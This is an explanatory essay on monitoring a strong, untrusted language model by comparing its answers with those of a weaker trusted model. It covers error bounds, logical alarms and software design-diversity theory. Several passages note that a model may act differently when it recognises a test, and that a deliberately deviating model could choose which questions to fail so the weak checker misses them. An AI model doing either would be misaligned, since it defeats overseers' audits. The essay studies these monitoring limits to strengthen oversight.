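# How much disagreement between trusted weak and untrusted strong models reveals

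## Checking a strong model against a weaker one that is trusted

Companies that build language models, which can answer questions and write computer code, usually have several available. The newest and most capable do the best work, but nobody can yet rule out that they would act against their users given the chance. Older and smaller models make more mistakes, but there is less reason to worry that they would do this. One way to monitor a capable model is to give the same task to a weaker one and have someone check only the places where their outputs differ.

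How much disagreement between the two models reveals depends largely on how often they fail on the same inputs. Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1970s, when some began commissioning more than one version of critical programs. Much of what we know about it comes from their experiments.

### Why pair the two, and what "trusted" means

Models now produce more than people can inspect, so developers increasingly leave the checking to other models, as Zhang and Shrestha (2026) observe in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute, describes the same trend in monitoring the step-by-step reasoning that models write out before they answer. An audit, meaning a check of an item against the truth by some means independent of both the strong and the weak model, would settle any single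 case. The second model is needed only because auditing every item is impractical, and comparing the two models helps developers choose which items to audit.

Researchers have proposed and tested monitoring of this general kind for language models. According to *Back to Basics* (2026), nearly all of these methods use a weaker, trusted model to monitor an untrusted one.

The word "trusted" is easy to misread here. A trusted model is one that its operators believe does not work against its users. The belief concerns the model's intentions and promises nothing about its accuracy: a trusted model may get every third question wrong. An untrusted model, for its part, may be right nearly all the time and may be entirely honest as well. Its operators simply lack good enough grounds to rely on that, so they check its output. (Computer security has a different usage, in which a trusted component is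 any component whose failure would break the system's security rules.)

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) compares a possibly misaligned model, whose goals may differ from those its developers intended, to an untrusted insider in an organisation. The precautions it lists are access control, logging, auditing and the detection of unusual behaviour. Employers take such measures against competent people who might mean harm, whereas training and having a colleague check their work would be enough for people who are merely careless.

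The tests developers run may not establish that a strong model can be trusted, because the model can recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Taylor and colleagues judge that this already threatens the validity of some audits for misalignment. A clean test record is therefore weaker evidence for a model than for an ordinary program, which can't distinguish a test from real use unless someone built in a way to do so.

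Operators often trust the weak model because it is weak. If it cannot plan a deception and keep it hidden over many tasks, it poses less risk of sustained deception. This judgement about its ability could be mistaken, but it explains why the trusted model in these schemes is usually the less capable one. An operator who could trust the strongest model would have much less reason to monitor it.

"Strong" and "weak" refer only to accuracy on the task in question. The capability gap is the difference in accuracy between the two models when each answers alone. Across the 48 pairs of models that Zhang and Shrestha compared, the gap ranged from 0.5 to 39.6 percentage points. The ranking may also change with the subject, so Zhang and Shrestha ranked their models separately for mathematics, general knowledge, code and reasoning.

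### Independent answers, or a review

A weak model can be used to check a strong one in two ways. In the independent form, both models answer the same question without access to the other's answer, and a program or a person compares the two answers. In a review, the weak model reads the question and the strong model's answer, then judges whether the answer is right.

An example from Zhang and Shrestha shows that comparing two models' independent answers can reveal an error that one model misses when it reads the other's solution. The problem is to count the natural numbers below 1,000 that have exactly three divisors. Such numbers are the squares of primes, and 31 is the largest prime whose square is under 1,000, so the answer is the number of primes up to 31, which is 11. Llama-3.1-8B stopped its list of primes at 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B answered 11 on its own, and that disagreement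 would have prompted a closer look. But when Qwen3-8B read Llama-3.1-8B's solution first, it worked out the correct upper limit, copied the list that ended at 29, and answered 10. It made this mistake even though it was the stronger model and had been told that the solution might contain an error.

Zhang and Shrestha call this anchoring. A review mixes what the checking model knows with what it has just read, so the model's approval is less independent than a matching answer it produced on its own. Another problem is that the untrusted model writes part of what the trusted model reads in a review.

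Reviews still have advantages. People often suppose that checking a solution is easier than finding one, and where that is true, a weak model might recognise mistakes in work it could not have produced. Reviews also suit tasks where good answers can differ widely. Two models that each write a thousand-line program will differ on almost every line even if both programs are flawless. Independently written programs can still be compared by running them on the same inputs and checking whether the outputs match, which engineers call back-to-back testing, but this method doesn't work for legal memos.

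Some experiments use both forms on the same material. In *Who Should Verify?* (2026), four models each answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general and professional knowledge, and then reviewed the other three models' answers, producing 8,000 independent answers and 24,000 reviews. The reviewers saw a short justification along with each answer, so any difference in results between the two forms cannot be attributed to seeing the answer alone. The questions also came from a subset that favours disagreement, so the results are a poor guide to how often these models would differ on ordinary questions.

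### Four outcomes for one item

Take the independent form and a single question. Each model is right or wrong, which leaves four possibilities.

| Strong model | Weak model | Do the answers differ? | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | normally no | |
| right | wrong | yes | false alarm |
| wrong | right | yes | exposed error |
| wrong | wrong | only if the two wrong answers differ | coincident failure |

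Someone who does not know the correct answers sees only the third column. A difference between the answers might expose an error by the strong model, which is what the operator hopes to find, or it might be a false alarm, which leads to an audit that finds nothing wrong with the strong model. The operator cannot tell which from the comparison alone. Agreement is ambiguous too, because both models may have given the same wrong answer.

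In the bottom row, where both models are wrong, whether they disagree depends on how many answers are possible. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers are always identical, so the strong model's error goes unnoticed. With four options there are three ways to be wrong, and with a free numerical answer there are any number, so two models can both fail and still differ. An audit will then find the strong model's error, but simply switching to the weak model's answer would replace one mistake with another. Definitions of disagreement in the literature differ on whether to count these cases. Zhang and Shrestha count only the questions that exactly one model gets right, which requires an answer key. The plain disagreement rate is the share of items on which the answers differ for any reason, and it can be computed without a key.

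The top row also has an exception, because some questions have more than one right answer. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, gives the example of a railway control system with two trains approaching the same stretch of track. Stopping either one and letting the other pass is equally acceptable, so two correct programs may make opposite choices. Whoever sets up a comparison has to decide which differences count, and a careless decision adds false alarms.

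### Two heads

The idea is older than electronic computers. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, trace it to the belief that two heads are better than one. They name Charles Babbage as probably the first to recommend giving one calculation to two computers, who in his day were people paid to do sums.

*The Calculating Engine*, Dionysius Lardner's 1834 article about Babbage's planned calculating machine, contains both the case for this method and the main objection to it. Lardner wrote that the most certain check on errors of calculation was to have people compute separately, and that the check was better still if they used different methods. But he also reported that people working separately often made the same error. Prony, who directed work on the great French mathematical tables, several times received the same wrong number from three or more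 human computers. Two other computers agreed in every figure on a wrong position for the star Chi Cephei. The astronomer Francis Baily suspected a mistake and recalculated the position, but got the same wrong figure on his first attempt.

Lardner distinguished these cases from a simpler kind of shared error, which comes from copying. The people who miscalculated Chi Cephei had not copied anything. However, thirteen sets of logarithm tables published in London between 1633 and 1822 shared six mistakes because their makers had copied from one another, going back to a Dutch edition of 1628.

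A spare part protects a machine against wear, because two parts seldom wear out at the same moment. It does not protect against a design mistake, because every copy contains the same mistake and all the copies fail together under the same conditions. Software does not wear out, so its faults are all design mistakes. Engineers responded with design diversity, in which separate teams build several versions of a system so that the versions do not share faults. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis introduced the best-known form, N-version programming, in papers of 1977 and 1978. Several teams each write a program for the same specification, all the programs run on the same inputs, and a voting mechanism takes the majority output as correct.

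With only two versions of a program there is no majority, so the system can only detect that they differ, which is often enough. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention a signalling system in the Gothenburg area of Sweden that turned the lights red whenever its two programs gave different results. Advocates also thought a second version would make testing cheaper, because working out the correct output for thousands of test cases is slow and expensive, and the two programs' outputs can be compared instead. An operator with a strong model, a weak model and no answer key is in much the same position. In all these uses, a second version helps only with the failures it does not share with the first.

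### Independence

Engineers hoped that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson give the standard definition, that two events are independent if learning that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. The probability that both happen is then the product of their separate probabilities.

Suppose a strong and a weak model answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the strong model gets 100 wrong and the weak one 300. If their errors are independent, the weak model also gets about 30% of the strong model's 100 missed questions wrong, so the two agree on a wrong answer about 30 times. They disagree on the 70 questions that only the strong model gets wrong and the 270 that only the weak model gets wrong. Auditing these 340 questions would find 70 of the strong model's 100 errors, whereas auditing 340 random questions would find about 34. Checking disagreements therefore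 finds about twice as many errors, although nearly four in five of the audits are false alarms.

Two models that fail independently still sometimes fail on the same question, 30 times in this example. If they never failed on the same question, their failures would also be dependent, and Littlewood and colleagues point out that designers would prefer this to independence if they could get it.

Suppose both accuracies stay the same, but the weak model now also fails on 80 of the 100 questions that the strong model gets wrong, perhaps because those questions are hard for everyone. Disagreement then exposes only 20 of the strong model's errors. The answers differ on 240 questions, and a random audit of 240 would find about 24 errors, so checking the disagreements is now slightly worse than checking questions at random. This change can't be detected from the models' accuracies, which are still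 90% for the strong model and 70% for the weak one.

Knight and Leveson suspected that real programs would be closer to this less favourable case, since people tend to make mistakes on the same parts of a problem even when they work alone. The 27 programs in their experiment did fail together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Whether language models do the same, and to what extent, is an empirical question.

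Engineers comparing two versions of a program could assume that a programmer's mistakes weren't placed to exploit the other version's weak points. A model that deviates on purpose might choose when to do so based on what the checker is likely to miss. For any such pair, we should therefore ask when their failures coincide and what changes if one side can choose where to fail.

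## What agreement and disagreement prove without an answer key

Suppose an operator runs a weak model and a strong one on the same questions and counts how often their answers differ. The operator also knows the weak model's error rate from earlier tests with an answer key, but doesn't know the strong model's. Some conclusions about the strong model's error rate follow from the two known rates by arithmetic alone, so they hold for any pair of models.

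### Bounds on the strong model's error rate

Take questions with two possible answers, one of them right. Let w be the weak model's error rate, s the strong model's error rate, c the joint error rate (the share of questions that both get wrong) and d the disagreement rate. With only two answers to choose from, the models disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. The weak model fails alone on a share w − c of the questions, and the strong model fails alone on a share s − c. Adding the two gives

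d = w + s − 2c

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell's *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014) expresses the same equation in terms of agreement, which anyone can measure on questions without an answer key.

The operator knows d and w, which leaves one equation with two unknowns. But c cannot be negative, and it cannot exceed w or s. If c is zero, then s = d − w. If c equals w, the strong model fails everywhere the weak one does, and s = d + w. If c equals s, then s = w − d. The strong model's error rate must therefore lie in the range

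|d − w| ≤ s ≤ d + w

If the weak model's error rate is w = 20% and the models disagree on d = 21% of questions, the strong model's error rate s can be anything from 1% to 41%. At the low end, the two models never fail together, and the strong model is wrong in only one of every 21 disagreements. At the high end, the strong model shares all of the weak model's errors and is wrong in every disagreement. An operator who is sure that the strong model is at least as accurate as the weak one can narrow the range to between 1% and 20%, but the upper bound is still twenty times the lower one.

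The same range holds when questions have more than two possible answers, as long as only one is right. Whenever the strong model is wrong, either the weak model gave the same wrong answer or the two disagree, so s cannot exceed w + d. By the same argument with the models swapped, w cannot exceed s + d. And since a disagreement requires at least one wrong answer, d cannot exceed w + s. The equation for d changes, however, because both models can now be wrong and still disagree.

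If the models agree on everything, d is zero and the range shrinks to a single value, s = w. If the checker is wrong on 20% of questions, the strong model is then wrong on 20% of them too, even though complete agreement might easily be mistaken for a good sign.

Two models with the same error rate e can disagree on any share of questions from zero to 2e. *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* (Jiang and Baek, 2022) reports that when a neural network is trained twice on the same data with different random seeds, the two copies disagree about as often as each is wrong. This finding concerns nearly identical models, so it may not hold for a weak model and a strong one.

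Madani, Pennock and Flake proved in *Co-Validation* (2004) that when one learning method produces two classifiers from separate training samples, their disagreement sets a lower limit on the average error. If the classifiers disagree on 18% of items, for example, the average error is at least 10%. Disagreement sets no useful upper limit, because a method whose classifiers all give one constant answer will produce no disagreement, however often that answer is wrong.

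### How many errors the comparison exposes

Even an operator who knew s would need to know how many of the strong model's errors cause disagreements. Suppose the weak model is wrong on 20% of questions and the strong model on 2%. The table gives the counts for 10,000 two-answer questions, first with independent errors and then with more errors shared by both models.

| | Independent errors | Larger overlap |
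|---|---|---|
| Weak model wrong | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Strong model wrong | 200 | 200 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 150 |
| Answers differ | 2,120 | 1,900 |
| Exposed errors | 160 | 50 |
| False alarms | 1,960 | 1,850 |

If the errors are independent, c is 20% of 2%, or 0.4%, and the disagreement rate d is 21.2%. The comparison exposes 80% of the strong model's errors, and the strong model is wrong in 7.5% of the disagreements. If c is instead 1.5%, d falls only to 19.0%, but the comparison exposes only 25% of the strong model's errors, and the strong model is wrong in 2.6% of the disagreements.

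The 1,900 disagreements contain 50 of the strong model's errors, against about 38 in a random sample of the same size. That margin hardly justifies using a second model. If the models' errors were independent, the ratio would be almost four to one. The advantage disappears when c reaches about 1.6%.

The overall disagreement rate is therefore a poor measure of what the operator cares about. More than nine in ten disagreements in both columns are the weak model's mistakes, so d mostly measures how often the weak model is wrong. Someone who saw d fall from 21.2% to 19.0% might even take the increased agreement as a good sign.

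A second equation separates the errors from the false alarms. Exposed errors and false alarms add up to d. Their difference is the capability gap, because false alarms minus exposed errors is (w − c) − (s − c), which equals w − s. Hence

exposed errors = (d − capability gap) / 2

The gap in the example is 18 points, so disagreement rates of 21.2% and 19.0% exceed it by 3.2 and 1.0 points. Half of each excess gives the 1.6% and 0.5% in the table. Two models with an 18-point gap must disagree on at least 18% of the questions, even if the comparison exposes none of the strong model's errors. Only the excess over the gap contains information about those errors, and half of it is false alarms.

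This identity is exact but hard to use without an answer key. The operator can easily measure d, but the gap depends on s, which is in doubt. An estimate of s from an older test might be off by a point, which would shift the result by half a point, the entire amount of exposed error in the second column of the table. Researchers who have an answer key can count exposed errors directly, and several have done so for language models. The identity still holds for questions with more than two answers if "disagreement" covers only the questions that exactly one model gets right, as Zhang and Shrestha define it.

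### Rare failures

An error rate of 2% is high compared with the rate of the failures that worry people most. If one output in 10,000 is harmful, finding it takes a lot of auditing even when the weak model disagrees with every harmful output. If the two models disagree on about 20% of outputs overall, 10,000 outputs produce about 2,000 flags, and only one marks a harmful output. An auditor who clears a hundred flags a day will find about one harmful output every twenty working days.

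Detection is already perfect here, so the problem is the number of false alarms. Auditing only the disagreements finds errors at most 1/d times as fast as auditing at random, so when d is 20% the speed-up is at most fivefold. A lower d would raise that limit, but d can't fall below the capability gap. For one flag in ten to be real in this example, the weak model could cause at most nine false alarms in 10,000 outputs, and a model that accurate would hardly count as weak.

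One way around this is to rank disagreements by strength. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), Gorbett and Jana run the first model's answer through a second model once and measure how unlikely the text is according to the second model. On tests of general knowledge, trivia and school mathematics, their measures picked out wrong answers better than the first model's own uncertainty did. An operator could audit the most unlikely answers first and stop when time runs out. The ranking is a statistical aid and gives no guarantee, since an error that both models rate as likely would land near the bottom of the list.

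### Reasoning from the answers alone

Sometimes the operator doesn't know the weak model's error rate either. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025), by the independent researcher Andrés Corrada-Emmanuel, describes a method that works even then. The method starts with every score the test takers could have earned under every possible answer key, then rules out the scores that contradict the answers they gave.

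If two models disagree on any question, they can't both have a perfect score. The bounds above show that w + s is at least d, so at least one of the models has an error rate of d/2 or more. For example, a disagreement rate of 21% proves that at least one model is wrong on at least 10.5% of the questions, but it doesn't show which one.

Agreement proves much less than disagreement. Corrada-Emmanuel writes that if two experts agree completely, no evaluation can be excluded. Strictly speaking, complete agreement rules out unequal scores, because identical answers must earn the same score, but that score can be anything from zero to perfect.

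He uses this asymmetry to build what he calls no-knowledge alarms, meant for the common case where language models grade other language models' work and nobody has checked the graders. The user sets a minimum standard, for instance that every grader must be right on more than half of the items under each true label. The program goes through every possible make-up of the answer key, such as how many items are correct and how many are incorrect, and checks whether all the graders could meet the standard. The alarm goes off only if they could not do so under any make-up.

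*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) gives an example in which three language models graded PaLM 2's answers to 281 arithmetic problems. Mistral Large called 27 of the answers incorrect, while GPT-4 Turbo called 234 incorrect and 47 correct. Suppose both graders were right more than half the time on each kind of answer. Mistral Large's 27 "incorrect" verdicts would have to include more than half of the incorrect answers, so there could be at most 53 incorrect answers. GPT-4 Turbo's 47 "correct" verdicts would have to include more than half of the correct answers, so there could be at most 93 correct answers. That makes at most 146 answers in total, but there were 281. We can therefore conclude, without solving any of the problems, that at least one grader fell below the standard.

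In this case an answer key exists. PaLM 2 got 237 problems wrong, and Mistral Large caught only 26 of them. GPT-4 Turbo did well on the wrong answers but recognised only 21 of the 44 right ones, so it too missed the standard, though narrowly.

A quick way to find where such an alarm starts to sound is to take the smallest number of times any grader used each label, add these numbers up, and divide by the number of items. The graders cannot all meet a standard above the result, which here is (27 + 47)/281, or about 26%.

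Corrada-Emmanuel's 2025 example comes from MT-Bench, a dataset for testing language models as judges. Each item shows two models' outputs, a and b, and the grader picks a, b or a tie. On 25 such items, the dataset's creators chose a 5 times, b 10 times and a tie 10 times. GPT-4 chose a 4 times, b 18 times and a tie 3 times. Corrada-Emmanuel checked all 351 possible combined counts of a, b and tie in the answer key and calculated that any threshold above 46% triggers the alarm.

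The totals he prints don't support a figure that low. With an answer key of 6 items for a, 15 for b and 4 ties, both graders would be right on at least two-thirds of the items under every label. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), his shorter paper on the same data, puts the alarm at 50%, but its item-by-item counts are compatible with such a key. The shortcut gives (4 + 10 + 3)/25, or 68%, but the true limit is two-thirds because items come in whole numbers. The method still works after this correction, but the alarm is less sensitive than he reports.

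Even his own figure was far from the graders' actual performance. When the graders were judged against the majority of human experts, the worst score on any label was about 14%, for ties. An alarm of this kind can prove that at least one grader is below a certain level, but not how far below.

Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges other limits. The alarm can't detect graders who agree on wrong answers, and when it goes off it can't identify which grader is at fault. He compares the alarms to smoke detectors, which don't show what is burning or how to put it out. Using the alarm also requires assuming that a correct answer key exists. In MT-Bench the human experts agree with each other only about 80% of the time, so an alarm might mean that the test is faulty rather than the graders. The documentation for his NTQR software library, *Logic tools to make your AI safer*, restricts the library to research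 and education for now.

Another weakness of the basic alarm is that it uses totals. Two judges might each choose "a" ten times and "tie" ten times, yet never make the same choice on the same item. Their totals would match, so the alarm would not go off. Corrada-Emmanuel notes that comparing the judges item by item would catch this. The disagreement rate makes that comparison for two models.

### What an assumption of independence adds

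To get from these wide ranges to an estimate, the operator has to assume something about how the errors overlap. Machine learning researchers have usually assumed some form of independence, commonly conditional independence, which requires the errors to be independent among questions with the same right answer. According to *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013), this may nearly hold for advisers who did not communicate, or for algorithms based on different design principles or sources of information.

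*PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, 2001) applies the assumption to co-training, which trains two classifiers on mostly unlabelled data by giving each a different part of every item. To decide whether a phrase names a person or a place, one classifier might use the phrase itself and the other the surrounding words. The paper shows that if the true label is the only thing connecting the two parts, then classifiers that use all the labels and still nearly always agree must both be tracking the true label, because nothing else could make them agree.

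Their theorem quantifies this. Let D be the share of items on which the first classifier contradicts the second, among those to which the second gives a particular label. With a large enough sample, the first classifier's error rate on that label is at most about D/(1 − 2D). If D is 5%, the error rate is at most about 5.6%. Two classifiers that both swapped "person" and "place" throughout would agree just as well, but a few labelled items are enough to detect this.

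The bound is more useful for two good classifiers than for a strong one and a weak one. If D is 21.2%, as in the example with independent errors, the bound is about 37%, which is useless for a model that errs on 2% of questions. Dasgupta and colleagues also concede that their assumption is at best approximately true in practice.

An operator who knows w can do better by assuming that the errors are independent over the whole set of questions. Then c equals w times s, and solving the equation for d gives

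s = (d − w) / (1 − 2w)

With w = 20% and d = 21.2%, the formula returns the correct 2%. With the larger overlap, where d is 19.0%, it returns −1.7%. The operator can tell from a negative error rate that the assumption has failed, but often the assumption would fail without producing an impossible result. If the strong model erred on 5% of all questions and shared an error with the weak model on 1.9% of all questions, d would also be 21.2%, and the formula would again put the strong model's error rate at 2%. The estimate is also sensitive to w. If the weak model's true error rate were 19%, the same d would imply 3.5%.

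With a third model, the operator doesn't need to know any error rate in advance. Platanios and colleagues proved that if three classifiers make independent errors and each does better than chance, their three pairwise agreement rates determine all three error rates exactly. This works because, for each pair, 1 − 2d is the product of the two models' values of 1 − 2e, where d is the pair's disagreement rate and e is a model's error rate. For example, a third model with a 10% error rate would disagree with the weak model above on 26.0% of questions and with the strong one on 11.6%. The values of 1 − 2d are then 0.576 for the weak and strong models, 0.48 for the weak and third, and 0.768 for the strong and third. If s is the strong model's error rate, (1 − 2s)² is 0.576 × 0.768 / 0.48, or 0.9216. The positive square root is 0.96, so s is 2%. The negative root would give 98%, which is ruled out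 by the assumption that each classifier beats chance.

Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues call this solution incorrect. The algebra holds when errors are independent over the whole test, but it can fail when they are independent only among questions with the same right answer. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues assume the second kind of independence, so the dispute comes partly from different assumptions.

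More seriously, real classifiers seldom satisfy either condition. Platanios and colleagues tried the three-classifier formula on NELL, a system that learns from web pages whether a phrase names, say, a river or a vegetable. Its builders had tried to make the classifiers' errors independent by giving each one different evidence, such as the spelling of the phrase or the verbs that occur with it. The formula's estimated error rates were off by 2.82 percentage points on average, and some fell outside the possible range. On about 20,000 labelled examples per category, the rates at which classifiers erred together averaged roughly nine times what independence predicts.

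The estimates were much closer, within 0.49 points, when they came from four classifiers and a search for the error rates that fit all the agreement rates with as little dependence as possible. This method works better with more classifiers. On a second task, matching brain scans to passages of a novel, the average error was 11 points with four classifiers and 4.4 with eight. With only two models and a known w, the solution with the least dependence is usually independence, so the operator is left with the formula that failed. The operator still doesn't know c, which tends to exceed its value under independence because some questions are harder than others for all models.

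## Probability models of failures that coincide

An operator who knew the joint error rate c could calculate how many of the strong model's errors a comparison exposes. Two probability models from the 1980s explain what c depends on. Both describe programs and programmers, but the mathematics applies equally to language models answering the same questions.

### One population of programs

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a NASA report, considers a population of programmers who could each write a program for the same specification. For any input x, θ(x) is the share of these programmers whose programs would fail on x. Later writers call θ the difficulty function. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) illustrates the idea with flight control software, for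 which landing in turbulent wind shear is probably a harder input than level flight in calm air.

Commissioning a program then means drawing one at random from the population. If inputs also arrive at random, the chance that the program fails is E[θ], the average of θ over the inputs, weighted by how likely each input is.

Now suppose two teams work without any contact, so that the two draws are independent. On a given input x, each program fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

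P(both fail) = E[θ²]

The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies from one input to another, is defined as E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives

P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the rate at which both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. If some inputs are harder than others, two programs written in complete isolation will on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

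Eckhardt and Lee explain this with coins. Suppose two similar coins each land tails 40% of the time under one set of conditions and 60% under another, and the conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time (the average of 16% and 36%) instead of 25%. Neither coin affects the other, but seeing one land tails makes it more likely that the 60% conditions hold.

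In the same way, when one program fails, the input was probably difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail too. Its chance of failing rises from E[θ] to E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ].

Littlewood and colleagues point out that the model's assumption of two truly independent draws is generous. Supporters of design diversity might regard such draws as an ideal that no real project could reach, but even with them, the failures aren't independent.

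Low failure rates don't make failures independent either. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, about 99% of inputs cause no failures in any program, and no input makes more than 10% of programs fail. A single program fails on about two in 10,000 inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on about one in 24 million inputs, but the case's figures imply about six in a million, which is about 145 times as many. Even so, when one program fails, the other fails with it only about 3% of the time, so comparing the two would expose about 97% of its failures.

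An artificial example from Littlewood and colleagues has a similar excess over independence, but comparing programs exposes a much smaller share of failures. It has five possible inputs and four possible programs. A randomly drawn program fails on 0.58% of inputs, and two such programs fail together on 0.37%, which is 110 times the rate under independence. The second program also fails in 64% of the cases where the first does, so a comparison exposes only 36% of the first program's failures. A large departure from independence therefore doesn't by itself show that a comparison is useless. To judge that, the operator needs to know how often the weak model is wrong when the strong one is.

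### Two populations

The same questions are unlikely to be equally hard for a weak and a strong language model. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the probability model to programs developed by different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures. Each method has its own population of possible programs, and so its own difficulty function, θA or θB.

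The derivation starts in the same way. On a given input x, a program from each population fails with probability θA(x) and θB(x), so both fail with probability θA(x)θB(x). Averaging over the inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are harder than average for one method tend to be harder than average for the other as well. It is negative if each method tends to have trouble where the other does well. For a weak and a strong model, the formula becomes

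c = w × s + Cov(θweak, θstrong)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two programs can in theory fail together less often than independence predicts. Littlewood and Miller found a negative covariance in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues called that case rather contrived and noted that measuring the covariance took 13 programs of one kind and 29 of the other. They saw no way at the time to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application.

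Littlewood and Miller also found an exact duality between the choice of input and the choice of program. Averaging failures over programs gives an input's difficulty, and averaging them over inputs gives a program's failure rate. By the same algebra, the chance that a random program fails on both of two random inputs is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of the failure rate across programs. A program that has failed once is more likely to fail again because it is probably one of the worse programs.

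In the example with four programs, a random program fails on both of two random inputs 4.6 times in 100,000, compared with 3.4 under independence. This excess is much smaller than the excess for two programs on one input, because the programs differ less in quality than the inputs do in difficulty. Testing one model on many questions measures its error rate, but finding out which questions other models would also get wrong requires giving them the same questions.

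### An example with hard questions

Suppose the weak model is wrong on 20% of two-answer questions, the strong model is wrong on 2%, and one question in ten is hard. The weak model gets 92% of the hard questions and 12% of the others wrong, while the strong model gets 11% and 1% wrong. Within each group, the two models' errors are independent. The table shows the expected counts for 10,000 questions, rounded to whole numbers.

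| | Hard questions | Other questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Weak model wrong | 920 | 1,080 | 2,000 |
| Strong model wrong | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Both wrong | 101 | 11 | 112 |
| Exposed errors | 9 | 79 | 88 |

The joint error rate is 1.12%, compared with 0.4% if the two models' errors were independent, and the covariance accounts for the difference of 0.72 points. As a result, comparing the models' answers exposes 44% of the strong model's errors rather than 80%. The comparison works well on ordinary questions, but more than half of the strong model's errors are on hard questions, and it misses nearly all of those.

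The two models disagree on 1,976 questions, and auditing all of them would find the 88 exposed errors. An operator who could recognise the 1,000 hard questions would do better to ignore the weak model and audit those, which contain 110 errors. In this example, agreement on a hard question is a bad sign, because both models are wrong on 101 of the roughly 172 hard questions where they agree.

Now suppose the strong model makes the same number of errors, but all on the other 9,000 questions. The weak model gets 12% of those questions wrong, so it shares only 24 of the 200 errors, and the comparison exposes the other 88%. The covariance is now negative, and the joint error rate of 0.24% is lower than under independence.

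Each model's accuracy is the same in both cases, and the disagreement rate differs by less than two percentage points (19.8% and 21.5%). The strong model's errors here depend on the questions, but a model that deviates on purpose could influence the covariance by choosing which questions to get wrong.

### When a different second version helps

Littlewood and Miller's results favour forcing diversity, which means requiring the teams to use different methods instead of leaving the differences to chance. For a system that fails only if all its versions fail, the best design uses every available method and spreads the versions across them as evenly as possible, other things being equal. Littlewood and colleagues explain that with five versions and three methods, it is better to build two versions by each of two methods and one by the third than to build three by the same method.

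This advice doesn't carry over to majority voting among three versions. Littlewood and colleagues report that mixing methods of equal reliability can give worse results than using one method for all three versions. In some of these cases even the single-method design is worse than running three copies of the same program.

The case for mixing two methods when either version is enough is that the product θAθB is never larger than the average of θA² and θB². The two versions in a mixed pair therefore fail together no more often than the average for two single-method pairs, one built entirely by method A and one entirely by method B. *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software* (Salako, 2012) presents a result of this kind, that when there is no reason to prefer either method, forcing diversity does no harm on average and may help.

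The mixed pair can still fail together more often than the better of the two single-method pairs, even when both methods have the same failure rate. Suppose method A fails on 20% of the first half of the inputs and 40% of the second, while method B fails on none of the first half and 60% of the second. Each fails on 30% overall. Two A programs fail together on 10% of inputs, but an A and a B program fail together on 12%. Littlewood and colleagues overstate the benefit when they write that, for fixed failure rates, using different methods always gives a more reliable pair.

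The difference is greater when one version is much weaker. In the example with hard questions, two strong models drawn separately from the same population would both be wrong on only 0.13% of questions, compared with 1.12% for the strong and weak pair. Comparing two strong models would expose more than 93% of the first one's errors, and the auditor would have 374 disagreements to check instead of 1,976. An operator worried only about accidental errors would therefore do better with another strong model as the checker. Using a weak model because it is trusted leads to more missed errors and more false alarms.

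The same mathematics applies to methods of checking a single program. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues define the difficulty of a fault as the probability that a given checking procedure misses it. Applying the same procedure twice is less effective than it would be if the two checks were independent, because the faults it missed the first time are probably the ones it is bad at finding. A different procedure may do better on those faults. An operator with time for a second check might therefore gain more from another kind of checker than from running the same weak model again.

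### From averages to a particular pair

These formulas give averages over all the programs that might have been written, and a particular pair may do much better or worse than average. Eckhardt and Lee note that two programs may never fail on the same input even if they come from a population in which every input is equally difficult. Drawing one such pair would not disprove the model. Popov and Strigini (1998), in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*, address the problem of predicting how reliable a specific pair will be.

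For two finished, deterministic programs, each program's record of actual failures replaces θ. The record is 1 for inputs where the program fails and 0 where it succeeds. The joint failure rate is still the product of the separate rates plus a covariance, but the covariance now depends on the actual overlap between the two sets of failures, which the operator can't calculate from the populations.

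Language models may allow a simplification, because their outputs are often partly random and the same model may answer the same question differently each time. We can define θ(x) as the probability that a particular model gets question x wrong over repeated runs. If the two models are sampled independently, their errors on that question are independent, so Littlewood and Miller's formula applies exactly to this pair. Estimating the covariance still requires an answer key.

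Splitting the questions into groups can narrow the range of possible joint error rates even when the operator doesn't know how the errors overlap. In the example above, the weak model is wrong on 920 of the 1,000 hard questions and the strong model on 110, so both must be wrong on at least 30. The joint error rate across all questions is therefore between 0.3% and 2%, and the comparison exposes at most 85% of the strong model's errors. Without the split, the operator couldn't rule out that it exposes all of them. In later work with John May and Silke Kuball, Popov and Strigini report that information about groups of inputs can sometimes give narrower bounds than other methods.

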